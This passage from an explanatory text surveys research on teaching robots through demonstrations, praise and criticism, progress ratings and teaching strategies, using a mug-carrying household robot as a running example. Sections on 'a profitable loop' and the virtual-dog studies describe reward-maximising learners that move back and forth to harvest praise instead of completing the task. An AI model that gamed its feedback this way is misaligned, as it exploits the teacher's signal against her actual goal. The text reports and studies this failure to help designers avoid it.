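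These figures make unstructured observation look somewhat worse than it is, because real trips aren't random combinations. The furniture stays put for weeks, and the owner mostly uses the same few mugs. She can also learn from trips that differ in several ways. If the robot spills coffee on most of its fast trips and few of its slow ones, she will probably work out that speed matters.

But the teacher may never see the contrasts that matter most. A policy that always keeps the robot 30 centimetres from the laptop will do so however long she watches, so someone has to run a different policy to show her another distance.

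### A viewing sequence for the carrying robot

Suppose the owner is about to judge how well the robot avoids the laptop. The designer could prepare ten short clips:

| Step | What the owner watches | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The current policy carries the same blue mug past the desk twice | Nothing |
| Contrast | Three policies carry that mug past the same desk, at 10, 30 and 50 centimetres from the laptop | Only the distance |
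| Generalisation | The policy she preferred carries a jug, then goes past a desk in a different place, then starts from the far end of the table | Everything except the distance it keeps |
| Fusion | Two policies each make an ordinary trip, with different objects and in different rooms | Everything |

The repeated trips show her how much the movement varies by chance, so she doesn't mistake a small wobble for a change in policy. The three contrasting trips should play side by side, with the arms reaching the desk at the same moment, and she should say how they differ. At 20 seconds a trip, all ten clips take less than three and a half minutes.

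The designer can make the contrasting policies in a simulator by changing $w_2$, the weight on closeness to the laptop, and planning a new route for each value. This is harder with a large neural network policy, which has no such weight to adjust. In that case, the designer might record a person steering the arm along each route, or plan the routes separately.

Covering tilt would take another sequence of three clips. Each sequence adds time, so a designer should save them for aspects the owner is likely to overlook. She already knows that a mug can spill, so she doesn't need one for tilt.

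At the end, the interface can pause a clip the teacher hasn't seen and have her predict where the arm will go next. If the desk has moved and she correctly predicts a detour, she has probably understood how the robot treats the laptop. If she gets it wrong, she can watch another contrast before giving any feedback.

### Choosing informative moments

Most of what a robot does is uninformative. An arm crossing an empty stretch of floor moves much the same way under almost any policy. Several groups have therefore written programs that select moments for people to watch, and Booth and colleagues review many of these programs.

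One approach looks for *critical states*, where the choice of action makes the most difference. It uses the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ again, this time for the robot's own actions. A simple measure of how critical a state is would be

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In the earlier example of the two routes, going around the laptop had a value of −2.4 and going over it −4.0, a gap of 1.6. In the middle of the floor, where a poor choice might add five centimetres to the route, the gap is 0.05. The program would show the moment before the robot reaches the laptop and skip the empty floor.

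However, these values come from the robot's own reward function. If that function counts only the length of the route, the values are −2.0 for going over the laptop and −2.4 for going around, and the gap shrinks to 0.4. The moment before the laptop now looks a quarter as important, and a short summary might leave it out. Critical states are therefore good at showing the owner what matters under the robot's reward function, but they can omit things the owner cares about that the function leaves out.

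If a program compares an old policy with a new one by picking the most critical states for each separately, one clip might show the arm beside the laptop and the other the arm placing a jar on the shelf. The owner can't tell from these whether the two policies would have acted differently in the same situation. Amitai and Amir found that people struggle with such comparisons. Their program runs both policies in parallel, looks for a shared state in which they choose different actions, and shows what each does from there in a single view. In the kitchen, the owner would see two arms start from the same place, one heading over the desk and the other around it. This works well for showing her what an update has changed, but it can't show her a fault that both versions have, because they would behave the same way.

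Hayes and Shah's program summarises a policy in words. To explain when a factory robot inspects a part, the program collects the recorded states in which the robot inspected one and looks for simple conditions that cover them. It might find that the robot inspects the part when the stock feed is on. A sentence like this covers many trips, but it can only use conditions that both the robot and the person have names for.

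Huang's group chose whole environments instead. They assumed that the person watching infers the robot's reward function as an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm would, and their program searches for the environments that would teach her most. Lage and colleagues compared this with the assumption that people simply imitate what they have seen. Under either assumption, the robot now needs a model of how the person learns, and that model can be wrong, just as its model of how she teaches can be. If she doesn't reason as the model predicts, another set of clips might have taught her more.

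### Getting used to a robot's movements

A simpler idea is to show people plenty of examples and hope that they get used to the robot. Dragan and Srinivasa tested this *familiarisation* in 2014. They generated arm movements in two styles, one that resembled human movement and one that was unnatural because the arm favoured its shoulder over its wrist. People watched the arm reach for various goals in one style, then chose from three options to predict how it would move towards new goals.

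Familiarisation improved people's predictions, but less than Dragan and Srinivasa had expected. People also predicted the natural movements better than the unnatural ones, possibly because a person watching a human-like reach can draw on her own experience of reaching.

Booth and colleagues suggest another reason why the improvement was small. During training, people saw one style of movement with many different goals, which is generalisation without contrast. They saw what other policies would have done only in the test. This explanation is plausible and would be easy to check by showing half the participants the alternative movements during training as well. Until someone does that, the result is stronger evidence against relying on lots of examples than it is for the four-step sequence.

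### The review of 35 papers

Booth and colleagues looked for the steps of variation theory in 35 papers on teaching robots or helping people understand them. None followed the full sequence. In the studies of praise and criticism, people usually went straight to fusion because they saw the situation and the robot's actions change together. In several of these studies, the policy also changed because the robot kept learning. The study by Cederborg's group was an exception because it kept the policy fixed while people gave feedback.

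A reviewed study by Sequeira and Gervasio shows why fusion is difficult to get right. Participants became confused about what the robot could do when there was too much variation, and overestimated or underestimated its abilities when there was too little. Repetition, the step that researchers most often skip, also has some support. Alexandrova's group studied an interface for correcting demonstrations and found that people benefited greatly from being able to see the robot's actions repeatedly.

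The review makes a good case that researchers have neglected the teacher's own learning, but it is weaker evidence that the four-step sequence would fix this. Booth and colleagues reinterpreted other people's studies and ran no experiment of their own. They chose the 35 papers mainly from leading conferences and journals, and for their influence or relevance, so the papers are not a random sample. None of the studies used the full sequence, so there are no results from it to compare with theirs.

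The labels are also somewhat flexible. Hayes and Shah hold the policy fixed and vary the states, which Booth and colleagues call contrast because they treat the states as what is to be learned. Dragan and Srinivasa also hold the policy fixed but vary the goals, and Booth and colleagues call this generalisation because they treat the policy as what is to be learned. Both choices are defensible, but a theory that allows either label for such similar arrangements is hard to prove wrong unless the researcher names the aspect to be learned before running the experiment.

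### Does the order matter?

Booth, Sharma and colleagues concede in an earlier workshop paper, *How to Understand Your Robot*, that teachers often ignore the prescribed order and that people still learn, though less effectively. They suggest that someone who has already noticed an aspect can skip the contrast. For example, a person who knows that a particular arm positions its shoulder before moving its wrist can go straight to watching it reach for different objects.

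If a robot keeps a list of possible rules, the order of the examples does not affect the final list, because each example eliminates the same rules whether it comes first or last. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend starting such robots with two positive examples that differ in everything irrelevant, before moving on to contrasts. If people need to see contrasts first, the reason must lie in human attention or memory, and only experiments with people can show that.

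Such an experiment could use the ten clips from the kitchen. One group would watch them in the order above, another would watch them in random order, and a third would spend the same time watching ordinary trips. If the first two groups predicted the robot's behavior equally well and both beat the third, the choice of clips would matter but not their order. The researchers should also let each group train a robot, because people who are better at predicting a robot don't necessarily give it better feedback.

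### A direct test with text

*Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested both theories with people who were teaching a text classifier. Elena Glassman worked on both this study and the 2022 review. The 18 participants labelled sentences, either from Yelp reviews by topic or from folk tales by emotion. The researchers' program, Mocha, learned readable rules from these labels. For instance, it might learn that any sentence containing "delicious" or "good" is about the product.

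Mocha then generated sentences that fitted the learned rule but probably deserved another label. From "Breakfast was delicious", it could produce one saying that breakfast was good but overpriced, which is about the price. The two sentences form a contrast because they differ mainly in the part that affects the label. The participant's answer corrects the rule, and the question shows her where the rule was wrong.

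Each participant spent 25 minutes with each of three versions:

| Version | Average number of labels | Difference from the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Generated sentences without variation theory | 70.8 | – |
| Sentences based on variation theory | 69.7 | No significant difference in speed, knowledge gained or usefulness |
| The same kind of sentences, with unchanged words in grey and changed words in black | 84.6 | Significantly faster on each batch, with higher ratings for knowledge gained and usefulness |

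The highlighting clearly helped. Without it, the carefully chosen contrasts did not produce a significant advantage, and participants said they had trouble spotting the differences. Gebreegziabher and colleagues argue that the two theories depend on each other, because highlighting only works when two sentences share most of their structure. That may be right, but the study had no version that highlighted arbitrary small edits, which would also leave most of a sentence grey. The benefit may therefore have come from alignment alone.

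The classifiers improved too. Their average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases, rose from 0.52 to 0.72 when the labels for the generated sentences were added to the training data. It rose for 16 of the 18 participants. But the classifiers used for comparison were trained only on the original sentences, so some of the gain could have come from having more labels, regardless of the theory used to select the additional sentences.

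The result on highlighting is the more useful one for robots. A robot's movement is over in seconds, while a reader can go back over a sentence, so people may need even more help matching up the parts of two movements than the parts of two texts. Differences in timing make that help harder to provide. If the new policy pauses before the laptop and the old one doesn't, an interface that stretches the clips to keep the arms together may hide the pause. Gebreegziabher and colleagues cite a related warning from Estes and Hasson that differences with no counterpart in the other case can also carry important information.

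The effect is less certain for ordinary owners. All but one of the participants had some experience with machine learning, and they rated their own knowledge instead of taking a test. Mental effort did not differ significantly between the versions. The study also didn't put people through repetition, contrast, generalisation and fusion in order, so it doesn't show whether that sequence matters. A second paper, by Gebreegziabher, Ai and colleagues (2025), uses variation theory to create training examples for the model, but it doesn't show whether people judge better after seeing them.

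### Helping the owner without steering her

In a mathematics lesson, the teacher knows which aspects are critical because the problem has a correct answer. The robot's designer doesn't know what the owner cares about, and the owner may not have decided. If the designer chooses the aspects for her, that could change her mind. Some of Mocha's users, for example, revised their definitions after seeing the generated sentences, and one began counting remarks about the staff as "service".

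This may be exactly what she needs if she has never thought about the distance to the laptop, because she can then consider it before any coffee spills. But if she watches three clips that differ only in distance, she may also start to prefer the largest distance simply because the interface has drawn her attention to it. The designer can reduce this risk by first asking her what she would look out for and by including "no preference" among the answers. It would also help to show her the drawback of each option, such as the extra time that a wider detour takes.

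Many judgements need no preparation. An owner who only has to say whether the mug arrived full and upright can start straight away. Preparation makes more sense when she has to compare two versions of the policy or decide whether the robot is ready to work unsupervised. A designer can also give the prediction test first, so that an owner who already knows where the arm will go in a rearranged kitchen can skip the clips.

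## Interpreting praise and criticism

When the robot carries a full mug past the desk and the owner says "good robot", its program has to turn those words into a change in behaviour. It may treat them as a reward to collect, as a measure of how good the action was, or as evidence that the action was right. These interpretations lead to the same behaviour for a single choice, such as whether to pick up the mug or the bowl, but can lead to very different behaviour on a trip with many steps.

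### Three update rules

Reinforcement learning normally treats feedback as a reward. The program stores a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, and after feedback $f$ it updates that value:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(f + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

Here $s'$ is the state that the action leads to, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The term with $\gamma$ passes praise back to earlier steps, so if the owner praises only the moment when the mug reaches the shelf, the steps that led there still gain value over time. According to *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), Isbell's group used people's critiques as rewards in 2001.

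TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, drops the term with $\gamma$. It learns $\hat R_H(s,a)$, a prediction of the feedback a person would give for an action. The simplest version keeps one number for each state and action:

$$\hat R_H(s,a) \leftarrow \hat R_H(s,a) + \alpha\,c\,\bigl(f - \hat R_H(s,a)\bigr)$$

People take a moment to react, so TAMER spreads each piece of feedback over the last few actions. An action's share $c$ depends on how likely it is that the person was responding to it. The robot then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) points out that this amounts to reinforcement learning with $\gamma = 0$. Human trainers have used TAMER to teach a program to play Tetris.

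In *policy shaping*, the program treats "good" as a statement about which action is right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, introduced a Bayesian method of this kind called Advise. To see how it works, suppose each of the owner's judgements is correct with probability $C$. Let $\Delta$ be the number of times she has praised an action minus the number of times she has criticised it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

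$$P(a \text{ is right in } s) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C = 0.8$, one "good" raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.94. A "bad" then lowers it back to 0.8. The program can combine this probability with what it learns from an ordinary reward, such as a point for every mug that reaches the shelf. Griffith and colleagues found that Advise did better in some situations than methods that convert feedback into rewards, and that it worked well with infrequent and inconsistent feedback.

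TAMER and policy shaping treat repeated praise and stronger praise differently. If "good" counts as 1, TAMER's prediction approaches 1 and stays there however often the owner repeats it, while policy shaping's estimate becomes more certain each time. If she calls one route "good" and another "wonderful", TAMER can use the difference to favor the second, but the simple policy-shaping formula above counts both equally.

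### What people did with a reward slider

All three rules assume the owner is judging something the robot has already done. Thomaz and colleagues found that people often use rewards for other purposes. They had 18 people teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake in a video-game kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. Sophie learned by the first rule above, with $\gamma = 0.75$. Participants dragged the mouse up or down to send a reward between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback and stated that participants could not tell Sophie what to do.

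Many people still tried to use rewards to guide Sophie's next action. Eight of the 18 gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object she had used last. Fifteen rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it stood empty on the shelf in front of her. Leaving it there achieved nothing, so they were presumably telling her to pick it up. But the program treated the reward as feedback on her last action. A robot's owner may also be trying to guide its next action when she says "good" as the gripper moves towards the right mug, before it has grasped anything.

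Participants also gave more praise than criticism. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most favored praise even in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also have stopped criticizing Sophie because a program like this doesn't visibly react to criticism, so she seemed to be ignoring it.

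People gave more feedback as the session went on, apparently because they realised it was helping. The researchers had expected them to give less. People also clicked on objects less often once they noticed that clicking made no difference.

All but one participant successfully taught the task, so a program can misinterpret much of the feedback and still learn a task this small. Being able to click on objects probably encouraged some of the guidance, and people who can only say "good" or "bad" might give less of it. But the preference for praise matters for any program that adds up rewards.

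### A profitable loop

Suppose the route from the table to the shelf takes three steps. The owner says "good" for every step forward, which gives the robot 1 point, and a mild "no" for every step back, which takes away 0.5. The trip ends when the mug is on the shelf.

A robot that goes straight there earns 3 points. If it steps forward and back for twenty steps instead, it earns

$$10 \times 1 - 10 \times 0.5 = 5$$

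It can keep earning for as long as she keeps responding.

The teacher judged each step correctly, praising the robot for stepping towards the shelf and criticising it for stepping back. A robot that treated her judgements as labels would go straight to the shelf. Repeatedly stepping forward and back raises the robot's score only because it adds the judgements together. She could prevent this by making the penalty for a step back as large as the reward for a step forward, or by praising the robot only when it arrives, but she would have to think about its total score.

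### Seven studies with virtual learners

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people give feedback with that total in mind. Participants taught a virtual dog to walk from the bottom left of a nine-tile grid to a house at the top right. The dog had to avoid a garden covering the four tiles at the bottom right, so the correct moves were up, up, right and right.

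The first set of studies covered isolated moves. In one, 39 people judged all 24 possible moves, each made by a different dog. Their scale ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). On average, their feedback for a six-step loop along part of the path and back through the garden added up to +1.20.

That sum would mean little if people thought one scolding outweighed several praises, so the researchers asked which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would prefer to nothing. Even when these answers were taken into account, 36 of the 39 people had created at least one loop with a net reward for the dog.

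Most participants fell into two groups. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded moves onto the path, even when the dog was walking away from the house, and punished moves into the garden. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier analysis of this experiment, found only one person whose feedback fitted a learner that maximises reward.

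A follow-up with 80 people tested whether the type of reward mattered. Half could choose only physical responses, such as a shock or a biscuit, and the other half only scolding and praise. In the physical group, 36 of 40 people created a loop, compared with 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

The second set of studies followed one dog over several simulated days as it improved on a fixed schedule, regardless of feedback. After two faultless days it walked the six-step loop, and 37 people gave it an average total of +0.67. In a longer version, the dog had seven faultless days before walking the loop, and 41 people gave it +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. People had gradually cut back their praise, though they still rewarded the correct steps on the path. Their ratings of the dog's ability closely followed its true ability, so they had not misjudged it. People therefore do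 wean a learner off rewards to some extent, but a program that maximises reward could exploit the loop long before they finish.

In the third set, participants taught programs that really did learn from them. There were three studies with 180 people each, and every participant taught one of six programs for ten days of up to ten steps. Four programs maximised reward. Two of these learned by trial and error and two planned ahead using a map of the grid. The other two programs inferred which policy $\pi^*$ the teacher wanted from the history $h$ of moves and feedback:

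$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Each factor in the product is the probability that a teacher who wanted policy $\pi^*$ would give feedback $f_i$ to that move. One program initially treated all 2,592 possible policies as equally likely.

People taught all six programs to stay on the path, but only the two that inferred the teacher's aim went on to enter the house reliably. The others tended to go back and forth collecting praise, and people did not reduce their rewards to stop them. In the first of these studies, people gave slightly more reward to the programs that planned ahead, which were better at exploiting these loops and harder to teach. The main result held when the programs stopped making random moves, and when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without tracking mud onto the carpet.

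The programs that maximised reward could be taught. A simulated teacher who gave a high reward for entering the house and punished backward steps succeeded with all six, but real people did not teach that way.

These results are strong evidence against adding up people's feedback as if it were an engineer's reward function, at least on a small grid with learners who have no wishes of their own. They are weaker evidence that "good" always means "that was the right action". The 16 people who rewarded a dog for being on the path would have praised some moves in the wrong direction. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it to reach the house. In the kitchen, "good" might mean that the robot is in a safe place, even though it is heading away from the shelf.

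Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, give a theoretical reason to treat feedback as information. They describe a student who keeps writing short, clear sentences after the mentor who praised them stops reading his work. A learner that cared only about praise would drop the habit once the praise stopped. Similarly, a robot should keep carrying mugs upright if its owner stops commenting after the first month, because she still wants them carried that way.

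### Discounting future praise

The loop disappears if the robot cares little enough about future praise. Suppose it stands one step from the shelf. If it finishes, it earns 1. If it steps back, returns and repeats this forever, the discounted total is

$$-0.5 + \gamma - 0.5\gamma^2 + \gamma^3 - \dots = \frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1-\gamma^2}$$

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Value of finishing | Value of looping |
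|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.62 |

The robot finishes when $\gamma$ is below about 0.82. At $\gamma = 0$ it considers only the feedback for its next move, as TAMER does. The experiments with virtual dogs are therefore evidence against making robots plan ahead for praise, but not against TAMER.

Knox and Stone noticed that researchers had been discounting human feedback heavily without explaining why. When an engineer writes the reward function, the discount factor $\gamma$ is rarely below 0.9. Most projects with human rewards used values between 0.7 and 0.9. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so praise expected one second later counted for 13% of its full value.

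They attributed the need for discounting to people giving more praise than criticism in tasks that end. Putting the mug on the shelf ends the trip, so the robot gives up any praise it could have received by continuing.

This changes if the robot treats the work as one continuing task, in which it goes back for the next mug and later praise still counts. Suppose the walk back takes three steps and earns nothing. A robot that keeps delivering mugs then earns 3 points every six steps, or 0.5 per step. Looping earns 0.25 per step, so even a robot that values the distant future should keep delivering mugs.

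In user studies by Knox and Stone, converting simple tasks into continuing ones reduced the problem and sometimes removed it. Their algorithm VI-TAMER learned successfully in this setting while giving weight to future rewards. They describe it as the first to do so with rewards from a human trainer.

Looking ahead can save the owner a lot of teaching. If the robot has learned that the shelf is the goal, it can plan a new route when she moves the desk. A robot with $\gamma = 0$ has to predict her reaction to each move in the rearranged room, and may need new feedback to do this accurately.

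However, VI-TAMER recalculates the value of every state. When Knox and Stone tested programs that mostly updated the states near their current position, the surplus of praise caused problems even in continuing tasks. A household robot has too many states to update them all, so treating its work as a continuing task may not solve the problem.

### Accepting an unplanned solution

Labels avoid the loop without any discounting, but they raise a different problem when a task has several good solutions. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), 26 people praised and criticised a program playing two versions of Pac-Man. As mentioned earlier, the human teachers did better than a simulated one, which judged moves against a single winning policy.

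Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people's tolerance of other winning strategies may be the explanation, but the comparison alone can't confirm this because real and simulated teachers differ in other ways too. The usefulness of the feedback also depended on the instructions people received and on how the program interpreted their silence.

Researchers often test a method with simulated teachers because these cost less than human ones and can give feedback indefinitely. But a simulated teacher programmed with only one solution is a poor substitute for a person, even if its feedback is consistent.

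### Learning from comments

"Good job" doesn't tell the robot which part of the trip was good. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, developed a way to learn from whatever people choose to write. Their program estimates how positive a comment is, works out which features it refers to, and fits the weights $w$ of a reward function:

$$\zeta = f \cdot w + \text{noise}$$

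Here $\zeta$ measures how positive the comment is, and $f$ lists the features it refers to. Suppose the robot carried a mug slowly and well away from the laptop. "Good job" covers both features equally, so a score of 10 gives

$$\tfrac12 w_{\text{slow}} + \tfrac12 w_{\text{far}} = 10$$

Many pairs of weights satisfy this. If the owner says "slow is good" with the same enthusiasm, the robot learns directly that $w_{\text{slow}} = 10$. If she says "you should have gone around the other side", $f$ contains the features of the route she wanted.

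The researchers had 104 pairs of people play a game to see what feedback they would write. One person, the learner, steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. The other, the teacher, knew what the shapes were worth and sent chat messages after each round. Teachers gave praise or criticism in 63% of rounds, gave a description such as "pink is good" in 34%, and mentioned something the learner should have done in 6%. They tended to describe the rewards early on and switch to praise as the learner improved.

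Another 148 people then each taught one of three programs. The first took each comment literally. The second added the assumptions that teachers approve of anything they name without comment and that features they don't mention don't matter. The third was a neural network trained on the messages from the first experiment.

| Learner | Average share of the best possible score |
|---|---|
| Literal program | 34.7% |
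| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Program with assumptions about conversation | 42.8% |
| Human learners in the first experiment | 44.3% |

The program with the extra assumptions did significantly better than the literal one and came close to the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores.

The assumption about omitted features suits a game about shapes and colours, but it could be dangerous in a kitchen. An owner who says "further from the laptop" still wants the mug upright. If the robot reduced the weight it gives to tilt every time she mentioned only the laptop, it would eventually spill her coffee.

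The neural network's main weakness was negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data, so it would struggle with an owner who often says "not so close". People typed their messages in this study. With speech, the robot would first have to recognise the words and work out which moment of the movement a remark referred to. A modern language model could handle a wider vocabulary than the keyword lists in the literal program, but it would still have to infer what the owner meant by leaving something out.

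### Rating progress

The owner could also rate how much of the task the robot has completed. In *How Much Progress Did I Make*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared these progress ratings with ordinary ratings of quality, both on a scale from 0 to 100. In an online study, 20 people rated progress and another 20 rated quality while watching recordings of simple robot tasks. The two groups did not differ significantly in effort or time.

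They then showed two new groups of 18 people five recordings of a robot making tea. These were the average ratings at the end:

| What happened | Progress | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Everything went well | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| The robot dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it, then finished | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| The robot missed the stirrer and stirred without it | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| The robot missed the stirrer, then went back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 |
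| The robot dropped the cup at the start and failed | 23.4 | 91.0 |

In the last recording, the robot failed completely, but its final quality rating was almost the same as in the perfect one. By then people seem to have been judging its latest movements, which looked fine. A program that learned only from those final ratings would treat the failure as a success. The progress ratings separated the finished tasks from the unfinished ones. People also agreed more about progress when something went wrong, although the difference was clearly significant in only two of the four flawed recordings.

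Progress has another useful property. Yu and colleagues define it as depending on the current state of the task, regardless of how the robot got there. A designer could therefore use the change in progress as the reward for each step:

$$f_t = p(s_{t+1}) - p(s_t)$$

The total over a trip is then the progress at the end minus the progress at the start. If a step forward takes the robot from 0 to 33, a step back loses those 33 points, so the loop earns nothing. This works only if the owner's ratings are reasonably consistent, because errors in them could make a loop look worthwhile. The tea recordings show that people can give sensible progress ratings, but they don't show that a robot learns better from them.

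Progress is also a poor measure of how the robot did the job. If the robot carries a mug over the laptop to the shelf, the delivery is 100% complete. To teach the concept "carried safely", the owner would still need to criticise the route or explain what was wrong with it.

### The readings in use today

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in 2026, uses judgements as information, with labels that describe the quality and speed of an attempt. Because these labels are not rewards that accumulate during a task, the robot has no incentive to prolong the task for more praise. People can also talk the robot through a task, which is the kind of guidance Sophie's teachers tried to give with only a reward slider.

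Developers still train language models using a modified form of the idea of maximising human approval. In Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers try to model human preferences. As in TAMER, a program learns to predict people's judgements, but developers then train another model to score well on those predictions. When the score applies to a complete answer, the model can't earn extra praise by repeating steps. A robot that received only one score per trip would also avoid the loop, but it would have to work out whether the owner was judging the tilt of the mug or the distance from the laptop.

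## Allowing for the teacher's habits and the robot's current behaviour

When the owner watches a trip to the shelf and says nothing, a robot using policy shaping learns nothing about what she wants, which can waste information. If she usually praises what she likes, a trip without praise probably had something wrong with it. If she speaks up only about mistakes, silence means the robot did well.

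Habits like these are *teaching strategies*. To see which ones people use, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, had volunteers train an animated dog to chase rats out of a field. Every two seconds a rat appeared from one of 12 places, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The volunteer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers then sorted the training sessions by what the volunteer did more than half the time:

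| Teaching strategy | After a right action | After a wrong action | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Reward | Nothing | 125 |
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | Nothing | Punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Nothing | Nothing | 3 |

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, an earlier paper by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues on the same studies, calls these 227 cases participants. They are sessions from 105 people, so some people are counted more than once.

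### What silence means

Loftin and colleagues model the teacher in two steps. She first decides whether the action was right, and gets this wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Then she either responds or stays silent. The probability of silence is $\mu^+$ if she thinks the action was right and $\mu^-$ if she thinks it was wrong. Taking her possible mistakes into account,

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

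$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

Suppose the owner misjudges one action in ten and is reward-focused, staying silent after 10% of the actions she thinks are right and 90% of those she thinks are wrong. She will then be silent after 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of right actions and 82% of wrong ones. If an action was equally likely to be right or wrong before her response, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.18 that it was right once she stays silent. For a punishment-focused owner, the two silence rates are reversed, so the probability is 0.82.

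| Owner's strategy | $\mu^+$ | $\mu^-$ | Right, given silence | Right, given "good" | Right, given "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

An owner's strategy changes only the meaning of her silence. "Good" and "bad" mean the same from all three owners, because once an owner has judged an action, her chance of speaking doesn't depend on whether the action was actually right.

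The algorithm built on this model is called SABL, for strategy-aware Bayesian learning. For each situation, it stores the probability that each action is correct, updates these probabilities after every response or silence, and takes the most probable action. Suppose the robot could put the jug in any of four places, each with a probability of 0.25. It tries the windowsill, and a reward-focused owner says nothing. The windowsill's probability falls to 0.07, and that of each other place rises to 0.31. If she had said "good", the windowsill's probability would have risen to 0.75.

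SABL has to be told the teacher's strategy in advance, and the wrong one can make the robot learn the wrong behaviour. If a robot assumes that this reward-focused owner is punishment-focused, it counts her silence as approval. When it does something wrong, she is silent 82% of the time, says "bad" 9% of the time and mistakenly says "good" the other 9%. The "bad" and "good" responses cancel out on average, so the silences make the robot more and more certain that the wrong action is right.

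### Inferring the strategy

A second algorithm, I-SABL (the I stands for "inferring"), works out the owner's strategy during training. It uses situations where explicit feedback has already shown which action is right. If the owner tends to stay silent when the robot chooses a wrong action in these situations, she is probably reward-focused, and the robot can treat her silence elsewhere as a sign of a mistake.

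In the kitchen, the robot might start by giving the three strategies in the table equal probability, so it can't infer from its owner's silence whether an action was right. Then it repeats an action it already knows to be wrong, and she doesn't react. A reward-focused owner stays silent after a mistake 82% of the time, a punishment-focused one 18% and a balanced one 10%, so the probability that she is reward-focused rises from 0.33 to 0.75. When she is next silent about something new, the robot gives the action a 0.30 probability of being right, instead of 0.50. If she had been silent after two known mistakes, the figure would be 0.21, close to the 0.18 it would use if it knew she was reward-focused.

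With many situations, there are too many possible policies to check one by one. I-SABL then starts from a guess at the right policy, works out which silence rates would explain the feedback if the guess were correct, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the policy stops changing. In each situation it picks the action with the highest score:

$$\alpha\,(\text{number of "good"} - \text{number of "bad"}) + \beta\,(\text{number of silences})$$

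The weight $\alpha$ is positive if the teacher is right more often than not, while $\beta$ can have either sign. For the reward-focused owner above, once her strategy is certain, $\alpha$ is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ and $\beta$ is $\ln(0.18/0.82) \approx -1.5$. Each silence therefore counts about 70% as much as a "bad".

Loftin and colleagues used simulated teachers to compare the algorithms in a grid world with 192 possible policies. The table gives the average number of steps before the learner identified the right policy.

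| Simulated teacher | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed in most runs |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Failed in most runs | 51 |

A learner that assumes its teacher is balanced learns safely but slowly, because it ignores silence. I-SABL comes close to the best result in the first two rows and avoids the failures. But these teachers, unlike real ones, behaved exactly as the model describes.

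### Results with people

The volunteers also trained real learners. In the first study, SABL assumed a balanced strategy and was compared with two programs that average feedback as numbers, one of them similar to TAMER. SABL learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions, and the other two did so in 17% and 19%. This result supports treating feedback as evidence instead of a quantity, but it doesn't show whether knowing a teacher's habits helps, because this version of SABL ignored silence. The gap may also partly reflect another difference, since SABL used only the last response to each action while the other programs added up all of them.

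The second study is the better test because it compared I-SABL with the same version of SABL. I-SABL learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two were about equally fast at getting half or three quarters of the situations right, and I-SABL pulled ahead only towards the end. This fits how I-SABL works, since it must learn some right answers before it can interpret silence.

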